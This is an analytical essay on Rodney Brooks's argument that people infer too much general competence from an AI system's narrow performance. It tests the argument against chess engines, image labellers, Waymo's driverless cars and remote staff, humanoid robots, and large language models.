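# Rodney Brooks's argument that people mistake AI performance for competence

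## What is the argument, and what were its first examples?

Rodney Brooks is an Australian-born roboticist who directed the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1997 to 2007. He co-founded several robot companies, among them iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and he is a long-standing critic of forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). One of his reasons for distrusting the forecasts concerns the people who make them. They see a machine do one task well, he argues, and credit it with everything that a person who did that task could do. Brooks calls this mistaking performance for competence. Performance here means how well a system does on a particular task that somebody has observed. Competence means the wider set of related abilities that a person who can do the task would normally have. (Linguists use the same pair of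 words, after Noam Chomsky, for something else: what speakers do, as against what they know of their language.)

Brooks set the argument out in two short texts. In 2015 the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think, and Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, answered with examples from chess and image labelling. Two years later Brooks (2017) posted an essay on his own website about seven ways of thinking that lead to mistaken predictions about AI and robots. This is the third of the seven, and he states it more cleanly there. In steps, it runs:

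1. People estimate what somebody can do from watching that person do one task.
2. Between people this works well enough to act on, although Brooks allows that prejudice can distort it.
3. On hearing that a robot or an AI system has done some task, people apply the same rule and assume the general competence of a person who does that task.
4. Robots and AI systems are very narrow, so success at the task is poor evidence about the tasks next to it.
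5. The estimate therefore comes out too high.

In one of Brooks's everyday examples, a traveller in a foreign city asks a stranger for directions. The stranger answers confidently in the traveller's language, and the directions seem to make sense, so the traveller also asks how to pay for the bus. The first answer wasn't about buses, but people who have one ability usually have related ones, and someone who knows a city's streets has usually ridden its buses too. Brooks doesn't state this fact, but the traveller relies on it when asking the second question.

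In another of Brooks's examples, a hardware store employee sends a customer who wants an electrical fitting to the garden tools, and the customer does not go back to ask that employee about bathroom fixtures. Inferring competence from performance can therefore lower people's estimates as readily as it raises them. Brooks concludes only that people overestimate machines, but the same inference should sometimes lead people to underestimate a machine after seeing it fail at something easy.

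The 2015 text mixes this argument with a complaint about vocabulary, which the 2017 essay treats as a separate mistake. "Suitcase word" is a term from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, for a word such as "think" or "learn" that has many meanings. Brooks points out that learning to use chopsticks is a very different experience from learning a tune, and a reader who hears that a machine has learned something assumes the human sense of the word. He lists 22 such verbs, from "anticipate" to "write", that researchers have applied to machines when only a small part of the meaning fits. Better press releases would help with this mistake, but they would do little to stop people from mistaking performance for competence, because somebody who watched a silent, uncaptioned film of a robot folding a towel could still conclude that it can do the laundry.

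### Chess

By 2015, eighteen years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, dozens of programs that ran on a laptop had higher ratings than any human had ever reached. Brooks accepted that they played better than people, but argued from how they worked that they had nothing near human competence at chess. Such a program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies, uses rules of thumb to score the positions it reaches, and picks the branch that comes out best. Its only explanation for why a move is good is that the move leads to a part of the tree where the opponent's options are worse. A strong human player can say what kinds of move are good, and why, and so can teach. The program can only be a sparring partner, and the learner has to make all the inferences. In the 2017 essay he added that a small change in the rules would not trouble a good human player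 but would cause problems for Deep Blue or AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016.

The point about changed rules has held up in part. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a neural network that plays without looking ahead. Its rating on chess's Elo scale is about 2750, which is grandmaster level. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, it falls closer to amateur strength, a larger drop than any grandmaster's. But engines that do look ahead, such as Stockfish, play the variant better than any human once programmers have given them its castling rules, so only some chess programs have this weakness.

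Lomasov and colleagues also trained detectors to find traces of six human chess ideas inside the network, such as the knight outpost (a square where enemy pawns cannot easily chase a knight away). Their most accurate detector picked out knight outposts 83.6% of the time in ordinary positions and 72.4% in shuffled ones. Across the six ideas, accuracy fell by about 4 to 11 percentage points. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks abstract understanding. These figures don't fully support that conclusion, because they trained the detectors only on ordinary positions, and some of the drop may come from the detectors rather than the network. The fall in the network's playing strength is clearer evidence.

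Teaching is where Brooks's description has aged most interestingly. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then went looking for concepts that humans do not have. They took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a line that it rejected, and solved for a vector v that told them apart:

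minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal activity at move t of the preferred and rejected lines, respectively. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small leaves most entries at zero, so that v represents something compact. A vector counted as a useful concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved by studying positions that exemplified it. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test, which compared AlphaZero's games with human games, removed 27.1% of the rest.

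The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, then tried new puzzles built on the same concepts. Together, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. One player improved from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts and got worse on two. With four players and no comparison group, this is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues call it. They concede that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for odd-looking moves in general.

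Still, this is hard to reconcile with Brooks's remark that making brute-force programs stronger brings no one closer to competence in chess. AlphaZero is not quite the kind of program he meant, since a neural network guides its search, but it is stronger than any human and evidently contained knowledge that the best humans could use. AlphaZero did not teach them that knowledge, however. The researchers extracted the concepts and chose the examples, and the grandmasters saw only moves, without a name or explanation for the idea, and worked out the rest themselves. This is much the same division of labour that Brooks had described.

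Explaining chess moves in words takes a large language model, the kind of text-predicting network behind chatbots. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked six of these models to explain moves to a club player. The researchers split each commentary into small factual claims and had a judging model check them with chess software. One false claim was that a queen move attacked a certain bishop. Without chess tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 10% of the checkable details wrong, GPT-5.4 got 22% wrong, and the small open model Qwen3-8B got more than half wrong. Access to a chess engine cut GPT-5.4's error rate to 9.2%. Even the best commentaries covered only about 58% of the points that human experts had made about the same moves, though this measure gives no credit for sound points the experts left out.

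Two months later, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, presented QUEEN, which plays at the level of a typical grandmaster and explains its moves. They took a strong chess network that gives no explanations and a small general language model, and added layers that feed the chess network's internal state into the language model. They trained those layers on questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check or what would attack a given square after a given move. They then repeatedly had the model analyse the positions that follow its best candidate moves, merge the analyses into an explanation of the present position, and train on the result. Seven rounds raised its estimated rating from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster on the same scale and 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol, a far larger general model. For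 each position, QUEEN gives a move, the predicted continuation, and a paragraph on why the alternatives are worse.

A language model can now explain chess moves, which the chess programs in Brooks's argument could not do. It is harder to tell how well it explains them. Bhaskar and colleagues treat playing strength as a proxy for the accuracy of the model's advice, use tactical puzzles to test whether the model can support its advice, and have other language models grade the coherence of the prose. None of these tests measures whether a player learns anything. Language models are also unreliable judges of chess writing. Hebbar and colleagues show that one gave 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary in which two of the three main claims contained errors.

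Chess programs seem to have developed quite differently from human players, who tend to get better at playing and explaining together. Engines surpassed every human at playing but could not explain a move. General chatbots explain moves fluently, though with many mistakes, and play far below grandmasters. QUEEN can both play and explain, so the example no longer holds. But it has both abilities because three researchers combined a program that could play with one that could explain, which lends some support to the fourth step of the argument.

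### The baby and the Frisbee

Brooks's other early examples come from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which had greatly improved image labelling in the few years before 2015. One well-known system could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. Brooks called this a very good performance, much better than AI practitioners would have predicted five years earlier. But he pointed out that although the system could give each pixel a probability of belonging to the baby, it could not locate the baby, or rule out that pixels at opposite edges of the picture both belonged to it. It might have detected an eye-like patch and a foot-like patch without any information about how eyes and feet can be arranged, so it might label a grotesque collage of baby parts as a baby. It was also useless for directing a robot where to reach to lift the child,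 feed it or change its diaper.

The photograph in the 2017 essay shows people playing Frisbee in a park. Anyone who can describe it that way can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, whether it is edible, about how many people play at once, whether a three-month-old can join in, and whether the day's weather suits the game. The labelling systems of the time could answer none of these questions, because they only produced labels and could not take questions as input. Brooks still thought they were useful for search engines, which need only labels because they show several results and let a person choose.

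Most of this has changed. Programs that outline each object in a picture became standard in the second half of the 2010s. Chatbots that accept photographs have been on general sale since 2023, and they routinely answer questions like the ones Brooks asked about the Frisbee picture. Anyone with ordinary knowledge of the world could answer five of his six questions from the word "Frisbee" alone, and only the one about the weather requires the photograph. The labeller mostly lacked general knowledge, and training on huge amounts of text has since given programs much of it. The robot that lifts and changes the baby is a separate problem, because it must also control its arms, which answering questions about a picture does not require.

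Does this later success refute Brooks? I would say it refutes the illustrations.

Somebody in 2015 who saw the label and assumed that the system could also answer the questions would have been wrong. Engineers had to build different systems, which now answer them.

Brooks's argument also came with a forecast, which can now be checked. In 2015 he wrote that people were grossly overestimating what machines could do "today and in the next few decades", and concluded that fears of runaway AI were unfounded. He was more careful about images, saying that nobody knew how hard the missing parts would be, how long they would take, or whether the approach would reach a dead end. He recalled that many researchers had once been sure that backpropagation, the learning method behind deep learning, had no future, and that they had been wrong. But a reader who concluded that machines would not answer questions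 about photographs for decades was badly wrong. The naive observer who thought the image labeller knew about Frisbees misjudged that machine, but had a fair picture of the machines of six or seven years later. People can know that a system cannot do related tasks without knowing how soon its successors will.

The fourth step is also an observation about the systems of its time, and it could stop being true. Brooks wrote in 2017 that "today's robots and AI systems" were incredibly narrow. The broader a system becomes, the less people overestimate its competence when they judge it from performance as they would a person's. Language models are the obvious place to check.

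### Earlier traces in robotics

The argument has had its present name since 2015. Parts of it appear in papers that Brooks wrote as a young roboticist between 1986 and 1991, but he used the word "competence" differently in them, and they don't show that he used the argument continuously for thirty years.

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, defined a "level of competence" as an informal specification of the behaviour a builder wants from a robot "over all environments it will encounter". He listed eight levels, each of which includes the ones below. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders about without hitting things, at level 3 it builds a map and plans routes, and at level 7 it reasons about how objects behave and changes its plans accordingly. The levels are a scheme for building robots, and the paper does not discuss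 people misjudging them. Like the later argument, though, it treats competence as covering a range of situations, so a robot has a level of competence only if it manages the behaviour wherever it goes. For the same reason, Brooks refused to build an artificial environment for his robot to succeed in. He also remarked in passing that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment, and that the complexity may be something an observer ascribes to the creature.

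Four years later, in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) complained that traditional AI demonstrated sophisticated reasoning in "rather impoverished domains" in the hope that the ideas would carry over to richer ones. He admitted that his own school had a similar hope, that ideas from simple tasks in messy surroundings would carry over to more sophisticated tasks. He also defended his robots against an objection that sounds a little like his later one. When audiences told him what his robots could not do, he called the implied argument fallacious, because nobody complains that a medical expert system cannot climb mountains, and an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though it does not play chess. This defense is compatible with his later argument, since a system's narrowness can be a good reason not to overrate it without being a good reason to dismiss the line of research.

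The closest precursor to the argument is *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991), which examined why famous demonstrations had worked. In 1963 Lawrence Roberts of MIT had shown a vision program that turned a camera image of blocks and wedges into a clean line drawing and matched it to stored models. Roberts had controlled the lighting, painted the blocks well and chosen the background carefully. Brooks wrote that the demonstration led people to think the problem of finding lines in images was "doable and solved", and another researcher cited the program as a way of getting input for his own. Almost thirty years later, no program could extract lines as clean from a single natural image. Brooks made a similar point about Shakey, a robot of the late 1960s that found its way around specially prepared rooms with plain walls, dark baseboards and a few large coloured blocks. Shakey's success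 persuaded the field that its general method was sound, but twenty years later no mobile robot could do everything Shakey had done in an ordinary office.

This is the same suspicion of a good demonstration, but the error is narrower. Roberts's admirers, who were specialists, assumed that a program that found lines in prepared images would find them in any image. They did not assume it had the other abilities of a person who can see.

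In the 1991 paper, Brooks also wrote that chess programs had been driven by performance and had taught little about human thought. He thought Go was different because its tree of possible moves was so much larger that any serious attempt would probably need "techniques much closer to those of human thought". He was right that chess-style tree search would not be enough, but he was also inferring something about how a machine would have to think from how well it would have to play. After AlphaGo beat a champion, he wrote that it had no idea what a game was.

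## How does it apply to self-driving cars and humanoid robots?

Chess has a fixed set of pieces, but every driver eventually meets something that no lesson covered. Even so, an examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and then licenses that person to drive for decades. This works because the learner already knows many things the examiner never tests, such as what a police officer's wave means or why a furniture van has stopped in the road. A passenger whose driverless taxi has just crossed town smoothly may well assume that the car can handle such situations too.

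In 2024 Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, put this mistake first among three laws:

1. People who see an AI system do a task at once estimate how good it is at related things, and they usually estimate far too high.
2. Most successful AI products have a person somewhere in the loop, whose intelligence covers for the system's gaps.
3. Unless somebody carefully limits where a system operates, there is a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix.

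The first law explains why people misjudge a car, but Brooks needs the third to show that the car lacks something. He argues that drivers handle odd situations by using general abilities that have nothing to do with driving, and that a car without those abilities needs training for every blizzard, tumbleweed and sheet of styrofoam. He calls each fix "AI-complete", meaning that it would require a complete AI. That seems too strong, since engineers can program a car to treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign.

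Brooks's second law points to a mistake that his 2017 argument did not cover. A passenger may credit a car with getting around an obstacle when an employee in a distant office made the decision. That passenger is already wrong about the car's performance, before inferring anything about its competence.

Brooks also makes a separate argument about how long driverless cars take to deploy. His 2017 essay used them to illustrate the last of its seven mistakes, expecting new technology to spread quickly, rather than the mistake of confusing performance with competence. Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway in 1987, and thirty years later nobody was running a driverless service. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, treats cars the same way. Brooks writes that hype can spread in months, while a research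 idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Deployment at scale, where he places driverless cars, typically takes twenty years or more for software and longer for hardware, and reshaping an economy takes over fifty.

Even a flawless driverless car would spread slowly, because factories have to build it and people keep the cars they own. A car that ignores a police officer's hand signals has a defect, however many are on the road. How the cars behave when traffic lights go out is therefore better evidence of their competence than the number of cities with a service, which indicates how quickly they are spreading.

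### Waymo and its remote staff

A power cut hit much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. By nightfall, stationary cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, were blocking many intersections. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, quotes the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Brooks concludes that Waymo had too few people on duty and had left what looks like a debugging feature in a finished product. Waymo promised an update that would let the cars proceed more decisively in a power cut. It also said it had trained 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its cars. Brooks remarks that first responders will already be busy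 in an earthquake.

Waymo did not say in its explanation how many of the 7,000 crossings needed an answer from a person, so it is hard to judge how badly this reflects on the cars. If only a few did, the cars could handle dark signals and the company had been too cautious. But if most did, the cars depended on people for something human drivers manage without help, and removing the check is a risk.

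Brooks had encountered the problem on foot a few weeks earlier, on the steep street where he lives. A delivery driver was moving a nine-foot load onto a truck's lift gate, and the load stuck out into the road. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Three times, Brooks had to walk straight at it until it backed away. After a while the car turned partly uphill, paused for a few seconds, and drove off the way it had come. Brooks infers that someone had directed it remotely. He writes that any human driver would have seen that the truck was going to leave uphill and would have turned around. This is one anecdote, and the remote help is a guess, but it shows what he means by non-driving abilities, since the car mostly lacked knowledge about deliveries.

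Waymo says its remote staff advise the cars and do not drive them. According to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026), nobody watches a car continuously. The car sends a request for information, and its software can reject the answer. Waymo told Congress that it had never used remote driving for driving tasks, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). In February 2026, it had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles a week. Human Progress, a website that collects good news about technology and living standards, published an argument that such a ratio proves the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone.

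The ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help, since a person can answer an easy question in seconds. Brooks has given two figures without citing a source for either. In 2024 he wrote that San Francisco's driverless cars were getting help every couple of minutes, and in January 2026 that help was "believed to be every few miles". Both can be roughly checked against Waymo's numbers. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles driven. If a car needed help every three miles, each worker would face about 113 requests an hour, or one every 32 seconds without a break. That is just about possible if most requests take a single click. Help every two minutes is much harder to believe, because even with half the fleet parked, each worker would get a request about every six seconds. The 2024 figure may have been right at the time, but it is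 very unlikely to be right for Waymo's fleet in 2026.

A published rate would be better than this sort of arithmetic, but all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to disclose one, according to his office's 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report also describes a Waymo that drove past a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The incident supports neither side, because the worker made matters worse and the car did not reject the bad advice, though Waymo had told the senator it could.

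Philip Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, whatever the companies call them, and that what matters is whether the car and the person together are safe enough. Waymo's own safety figures are impressive. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, reports that the company counts 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. By November, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

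In the same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It also recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed lanes and did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Earlier recalls concerned flooded roads, stopped school buses, chains, gates and utility poles, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

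This looks a lot like Brooks's long tail. The construction zones are the strongest example on the list, because Waymo had already tried to fix that problem. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, took corrective action, and resumed the rides from late July, but the cars kept entering construction zones.

The crash figures and the recalls don't contradict each other. A machine that never drinks, texts or gets tired can crash far less often than people do and still fail to stop when a police officer holds up a hand. Nobody would expect a person with such a good driving record to misread a hand signal, because in people these abilities go together. The cars are a good example of Brooks's first law, but they also show that a machine can lack a person's general competence and still do the job more safely. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told *Fortune* that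 "you get in it, you expect it to work perfectly," but added that people shouldn't.

### Scoring a prediction

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he promised to review every year until 2050. Many carry the label NET, for "no earlier than". He predicted that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would come no earlier than 2032, even in a restricted part of one major US city.

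In January 2025, Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted, eight years early. He did not mark the prediction wrong, because people still helped the cars remotely and the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* still listed it as open in July 2026. The prediction has failed unless remote help or dropping passengers around the corner disqualifies the service, in which case he can still be right.

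Brooks bases his point about drop-offs on his original wording. He wrote in 2018 that he meant what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do, but a Waymo rarely drops him off right at his house. In the August 2026 essay, he describes a ride that ended somewhere else even after he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

The point about remote help is more open to the complaint that he redefines terms to stay right. The 2018 prediction does not mention remote staff. Since January 2025 he has also used the label "hemming and hawing" for cases where something looks just like what he said would take longer, but is not what people had expected. He replies that other people changed the meaning. Companies had promised cars that would drive themselves, but Waymo has three groups of people who step in: customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic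 light, and gig workers who get around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. He says people may be happy with what Waymo delivered, but it was not what the industry promised.

Brooks has a point about executives' promises. He has long displayed a chart of twenty forecasts they had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. But since 2021, SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, has expressly provided for remote assistance to driverless cars, which it distinguishes from remote driving. Waymo's cars are driverless under that standard.

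Brooks's own scoring isn't consistent either. He had also predicted that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. In July 2026 he decided to count services with remote help towards this prediction, since the world had changed "out from under me". This was generous, but he still declared the prediction safe, because Waymo was heading for only ten major cities by the end of the year. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, the inexact drop-offs would be the only reason not to call it wrong by eight years. His caution looks right in the fifty-city prediction, which is about how fast a service spreads, but he was too pessimistic, or very nearly so, in the 2032 prediction about what the cars can do.

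### Humanoid robots

People may overestimate a humanoid robot before it has done anything. In 2024 Brooks published a second set of laws, *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*. The first is that a robot's appearance makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is, and that customers will reject a robot that doesn't keep it. The Roomba, a low disk with a handle, looks as if it can clean floors and be picked up, and nobody expects it to climb stairs or wash windows. By the same rule, a machine with a head, two legs and five-fingered hands looks as if it can do everything a person can.

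Videos then strengthen the impression. Somebody who can turn a somersault can surely cross a cluttered living room, so viewers assume that a somersaulting robot can too. Brooks calls these performances "humanoid robot theater". He writes in the 2026 scorecard that the robots perform on hard surfaces after practising by trial and error for exactly those floors and walls. A four-year-old can walk into a strange house, open a door with an unfamiliar handle and climb the stairs, but in July 2026 Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps. A video also need not show how many takes it required, or whether a person was operating the robot by remote control. His third law of robotics is that a technology needs more than ten years after the first laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each additional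 nine of reliability. At Waymo's half a million rides a week, 99.9% would mean 500 failed rides.

The argument so far is that people infer a machine's competence from its performance, with its appearance as an extra cue. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, which Brooks published in September 2025, makes a separate argument about engineering. Companies such as Figure and Tesla were planning to train robots' hands on videos of people at work. They hoped to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, in which a network learned from huge amounts of data with little human guidance.

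Brooks replies that engineers first put each kind of data into a form that suited the task. Speech systems cut sound into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering that preserve what a human listener needs. Image networks have a built-in structure that lets them recognise a cat anywhere in the picture, and language models start from text already broken into words and parts of words. Nobody has developed comparable methods for recording, storing and replaying touch.

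Hands depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. He also thinks they are wrong to train robots to map sensor readings directly to the next movement, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

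Brooks's comparison with language models can be used against his argument. He admits in the essay that nearly everyone had expected a machine to need experience of the world before it could handle language, and that the models managed without it. A reader asked in the comments whether enough video might similarly teach robots to use their hands. Another objected that a person who suddenly loses a sense tells us little about a machine that has learned with other sensors from the start. Brooks answered that he had nothing against other sensors and was arguing only that ordinary cameras would not be enough. This claim is narrower and more plausible than the one his title suggests.

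Brooks also worries about the safety of walking robots. Humanoids keep their balance by pumping energy into stiff legs, and when one falls, the legs can hit anybody nearby. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy, so a half-sized robot can be harmless when a full-sized one isn't. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away. He also has a commercial interest, since his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots. Investors have asked him why it bothers when, in their view, humanoids will soon do most human jobs.

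Robots have begun to work in places where they were not trained. In April 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, and had it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. In 2026, with π0.7, the company moved on to tasks outside the training data. This weakens the claim that robots are always narrow. Someone who sees such a robot clear one kitchen can reasonably expect that it can clear another, though not that it will manage every time. It is weaker evidence against what Brooks says about hands and legs, because π0.5's robots rolled on wheels and picked things up with two-fingered grippers. They could not have climbed a step or found a key at the bottom of a bag by feel. Brooks expects successful robots to be built this way. He predicts that in fifteen years there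 will be plenty of robots that people still call humanoids, many of them with wheels for feet and grippers for hands.

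## Does the argument fit large language models?

Brooks thinks large language models (LLMs) have made it easier to mistake performance for competence. They ought to have made it harder, because users don't have to guess what a chatbot can do from a single answer. A chatbot that has just answered a question about a Frisbee will also explain bus fares or where hardware stores usually keep the light switches, and asking takes only a few seconds.

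Fluency is weaker evidence of competence in an LLM than in a person. Interviewers, examiners and juries judge strangers largely by how they talk, and this works tolerably well. Somebody who can discuss tenancy law for ten minutes without stumbling has nearly always studied it, and can probably say whether a particular landlord is breaking it, because people have hardly any other way of learning to talk like that. An LLM can become fluent by learning from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which, and early models wrote smoothly about the law well before they got it right.

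### From GPT-4 to the steam engine

Within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, Brooks argued in *What Will Transformers Transform?* that people who took ChatGPT for the arrival of general intelligence were mistaking performance for competence. He wrote that GPT models could not reason and had no model of the world, only correlations between words.

Brooks gave examples that other people had collected. In one, somebody told ChatGPT that a table hadn't fitted in a car because it was too small, and asked what was too small. ChatGPT answered that the table was, and then agreed that a smaller car might help. In other examples, ChatGPT was funny. Brooks pointed out that no person could be so quick-witted and also so bad at reasoning about numbers and space, so people who saw only the jokes would misjudge ChatGPT.

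This is a good case of the mistake Brooks had described, but the table can mislead people too. Nobody would trust a person who recommended the smaller car with anything that called for thought, but concluding the same about ChatGPT from one bad answer would repeat the hardware store inference. Brooks also gave a reason that doesn't depend on examples, that the system only predicts words. But the training task doesn't determine what a system learns. AlphaZero trained only to win games, and McGrath and colleagues still found human chess concepts inside it. Likewise, it is hard to predict the last line of a long calculation reliably without doing the calculation.

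Brooks asked whether he was wrong. Scepticism had been right about every earlier hype cycle, he reasoned, so perhaps he was "just pattern matching", roughly the criticism he had made of GPT. He left that question to be settled later, but he made some predictions that can be tested. He predicted that reliable applications would need such tight limits on the model that its creativity would suffer. He also predicted that GPT models of any size would never produce original work themselves, and that some other engine attached to them would have to do it. Finally, he predicted that no viable robot would make serious use of them before 2030, because the words would have no connection to the world.

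That spring he told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that LLMs would not become general intelligence, again because they lacked an "underlying model of the world". In *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize*, Tangermann quotes him on using one for obscure programming problems. It answered with complete confidence and he "sort of" believed it, but half the time it was completely wrong and he would lose two or three hours. Brooks had been programming for decades and had published a warning against this error, yet the model's fluency still partly persuaded him. The Colorado television station KOAA highlighted his remark in the interview that LLMs were "a little surprising" and showed how much of human language is rote. He took their unexpected success as a sign that producing language is less demanding than it had seemed, rather than that the machines were more capable.

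By December, Brooks was writing in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink* that the Turing Test had "evaporated". In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a substitute for asking whether machines can think. It therefore relies on conversation as evidence of much else, and Brooks's argument gives a reason to distrust the test.

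In 2024 Brooks went further, writing in his laws of AI that LLMs "cannot reason at all" and that anybody who called what they do "reasoning but different" would badly mispredict how well the technology would work. He was less dismissive of their usefulness. PYMNTS's *iRobot Co-Founder* quotes him as saying that June, "I'm not saying LLMs are not important".

In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), Brooks explained the hype about LLMs and humanoids in much the same way. An LLM's language, like a humanoid's body, leads people to expect human abilities, in this case everything an articulate person can do, so they conclude that it could take over any white-collar job. He called this "the classic con", in which a fast talker persuades people that there is more to him than there is. Further questions usually expose a human bluffer, who hesitates or changes the subject,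 but the ChatGPT of 2023 answered the tenth question as smoothly as the first, so asking helped only those who could check the answers. The comparison also assumes that LLMs lack the abilities their fluency suggests. Brooks said that fluent people can usually reason and tell true from false, while LLMs can only predict likely next words.

In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks repeated that an LLM gives "something that sounds like an answer", but he also conceded that coding assistants had improved rapidly over the previous year. He called this real progress in a "high impact, but narrow use field", and credited it to companies constraining their models, since more training did not necessarily help. He contrasted this with his first use of ChatGPT, about three years earlier, when it invented library calls for his new Mac and apologised when he asked for the documentation. In his 2023 essay,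 he wrote that ChatGPT had given him accurate instructions for the wrong processor, so the two accounts may describe separate requests.

It is strange to call programming "narrow", because people write programs to run payrolls, fly aircraft and train other AI systems, and a coding assistant has to work out from a loosely worded request what the user wants and what has gone wrong. Brooks identified a more convincing limitation of LLMs in the same scorecard. In 2018 he had predicted that a conversational agent with long-term context could be on sale by 2025. He now called that too optimistic, because LLMs still needed some form of memory for past episodes and probably continuous updating as well.

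Brooks's latest essay is much more cautious about the limits of the technology. *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026) tells the history of steam, which pumped out coal mines from 1712, later drove mills, trains and ships, and was generating electricity by the 1880s. It then lost the competition to power cars and was no use for aeroplanes. Brooks writes that neural networks and reinforcement learning are having "tremendous success after success" but may also reach a limit, and that nobody knows when or how far they can go. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding results. Since late 2024, developers have used it heavily to train LLMs on problems with checkable answers, which rewards correct answers rather than plausible ones. In 2023, Brooks relied on a description of LLMs as correlations between words, which leaves out this training. He published the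 steam essay on 8 November 2026, twelve days before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared.

### Three claims that come apart

Brooks's statements about LLMs contain three separate claims:

1. People overestimate them.
2. They are narrow.
3. They do not reason.

He usually makes these together, with the narrowness and the lack of reasoning explaining why the estimates are too high. But people can overestimate a system that has wide abilities and reasons well, as a little arithmetic shows. Let a be a machine's score on a task that somebody has watched, measured in standard deviations above the average person. Let r be the correlation, among people, between that task and a related one. An observer who judges the machine as if it were a person will expect:

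score on the related task = r × a

Suppose the machine scores 4 on the task the observer watched, and r is 0.5. The observer expects a score of 2 on the related task. If the machine scores 1, the observer has overestimated it by one standard deviation. If it scores 3, the observer has underestimated it by the same amount. Even a score of 1 beats about 84% of people on a bell curve, so the machine is good at both tasks in either case.

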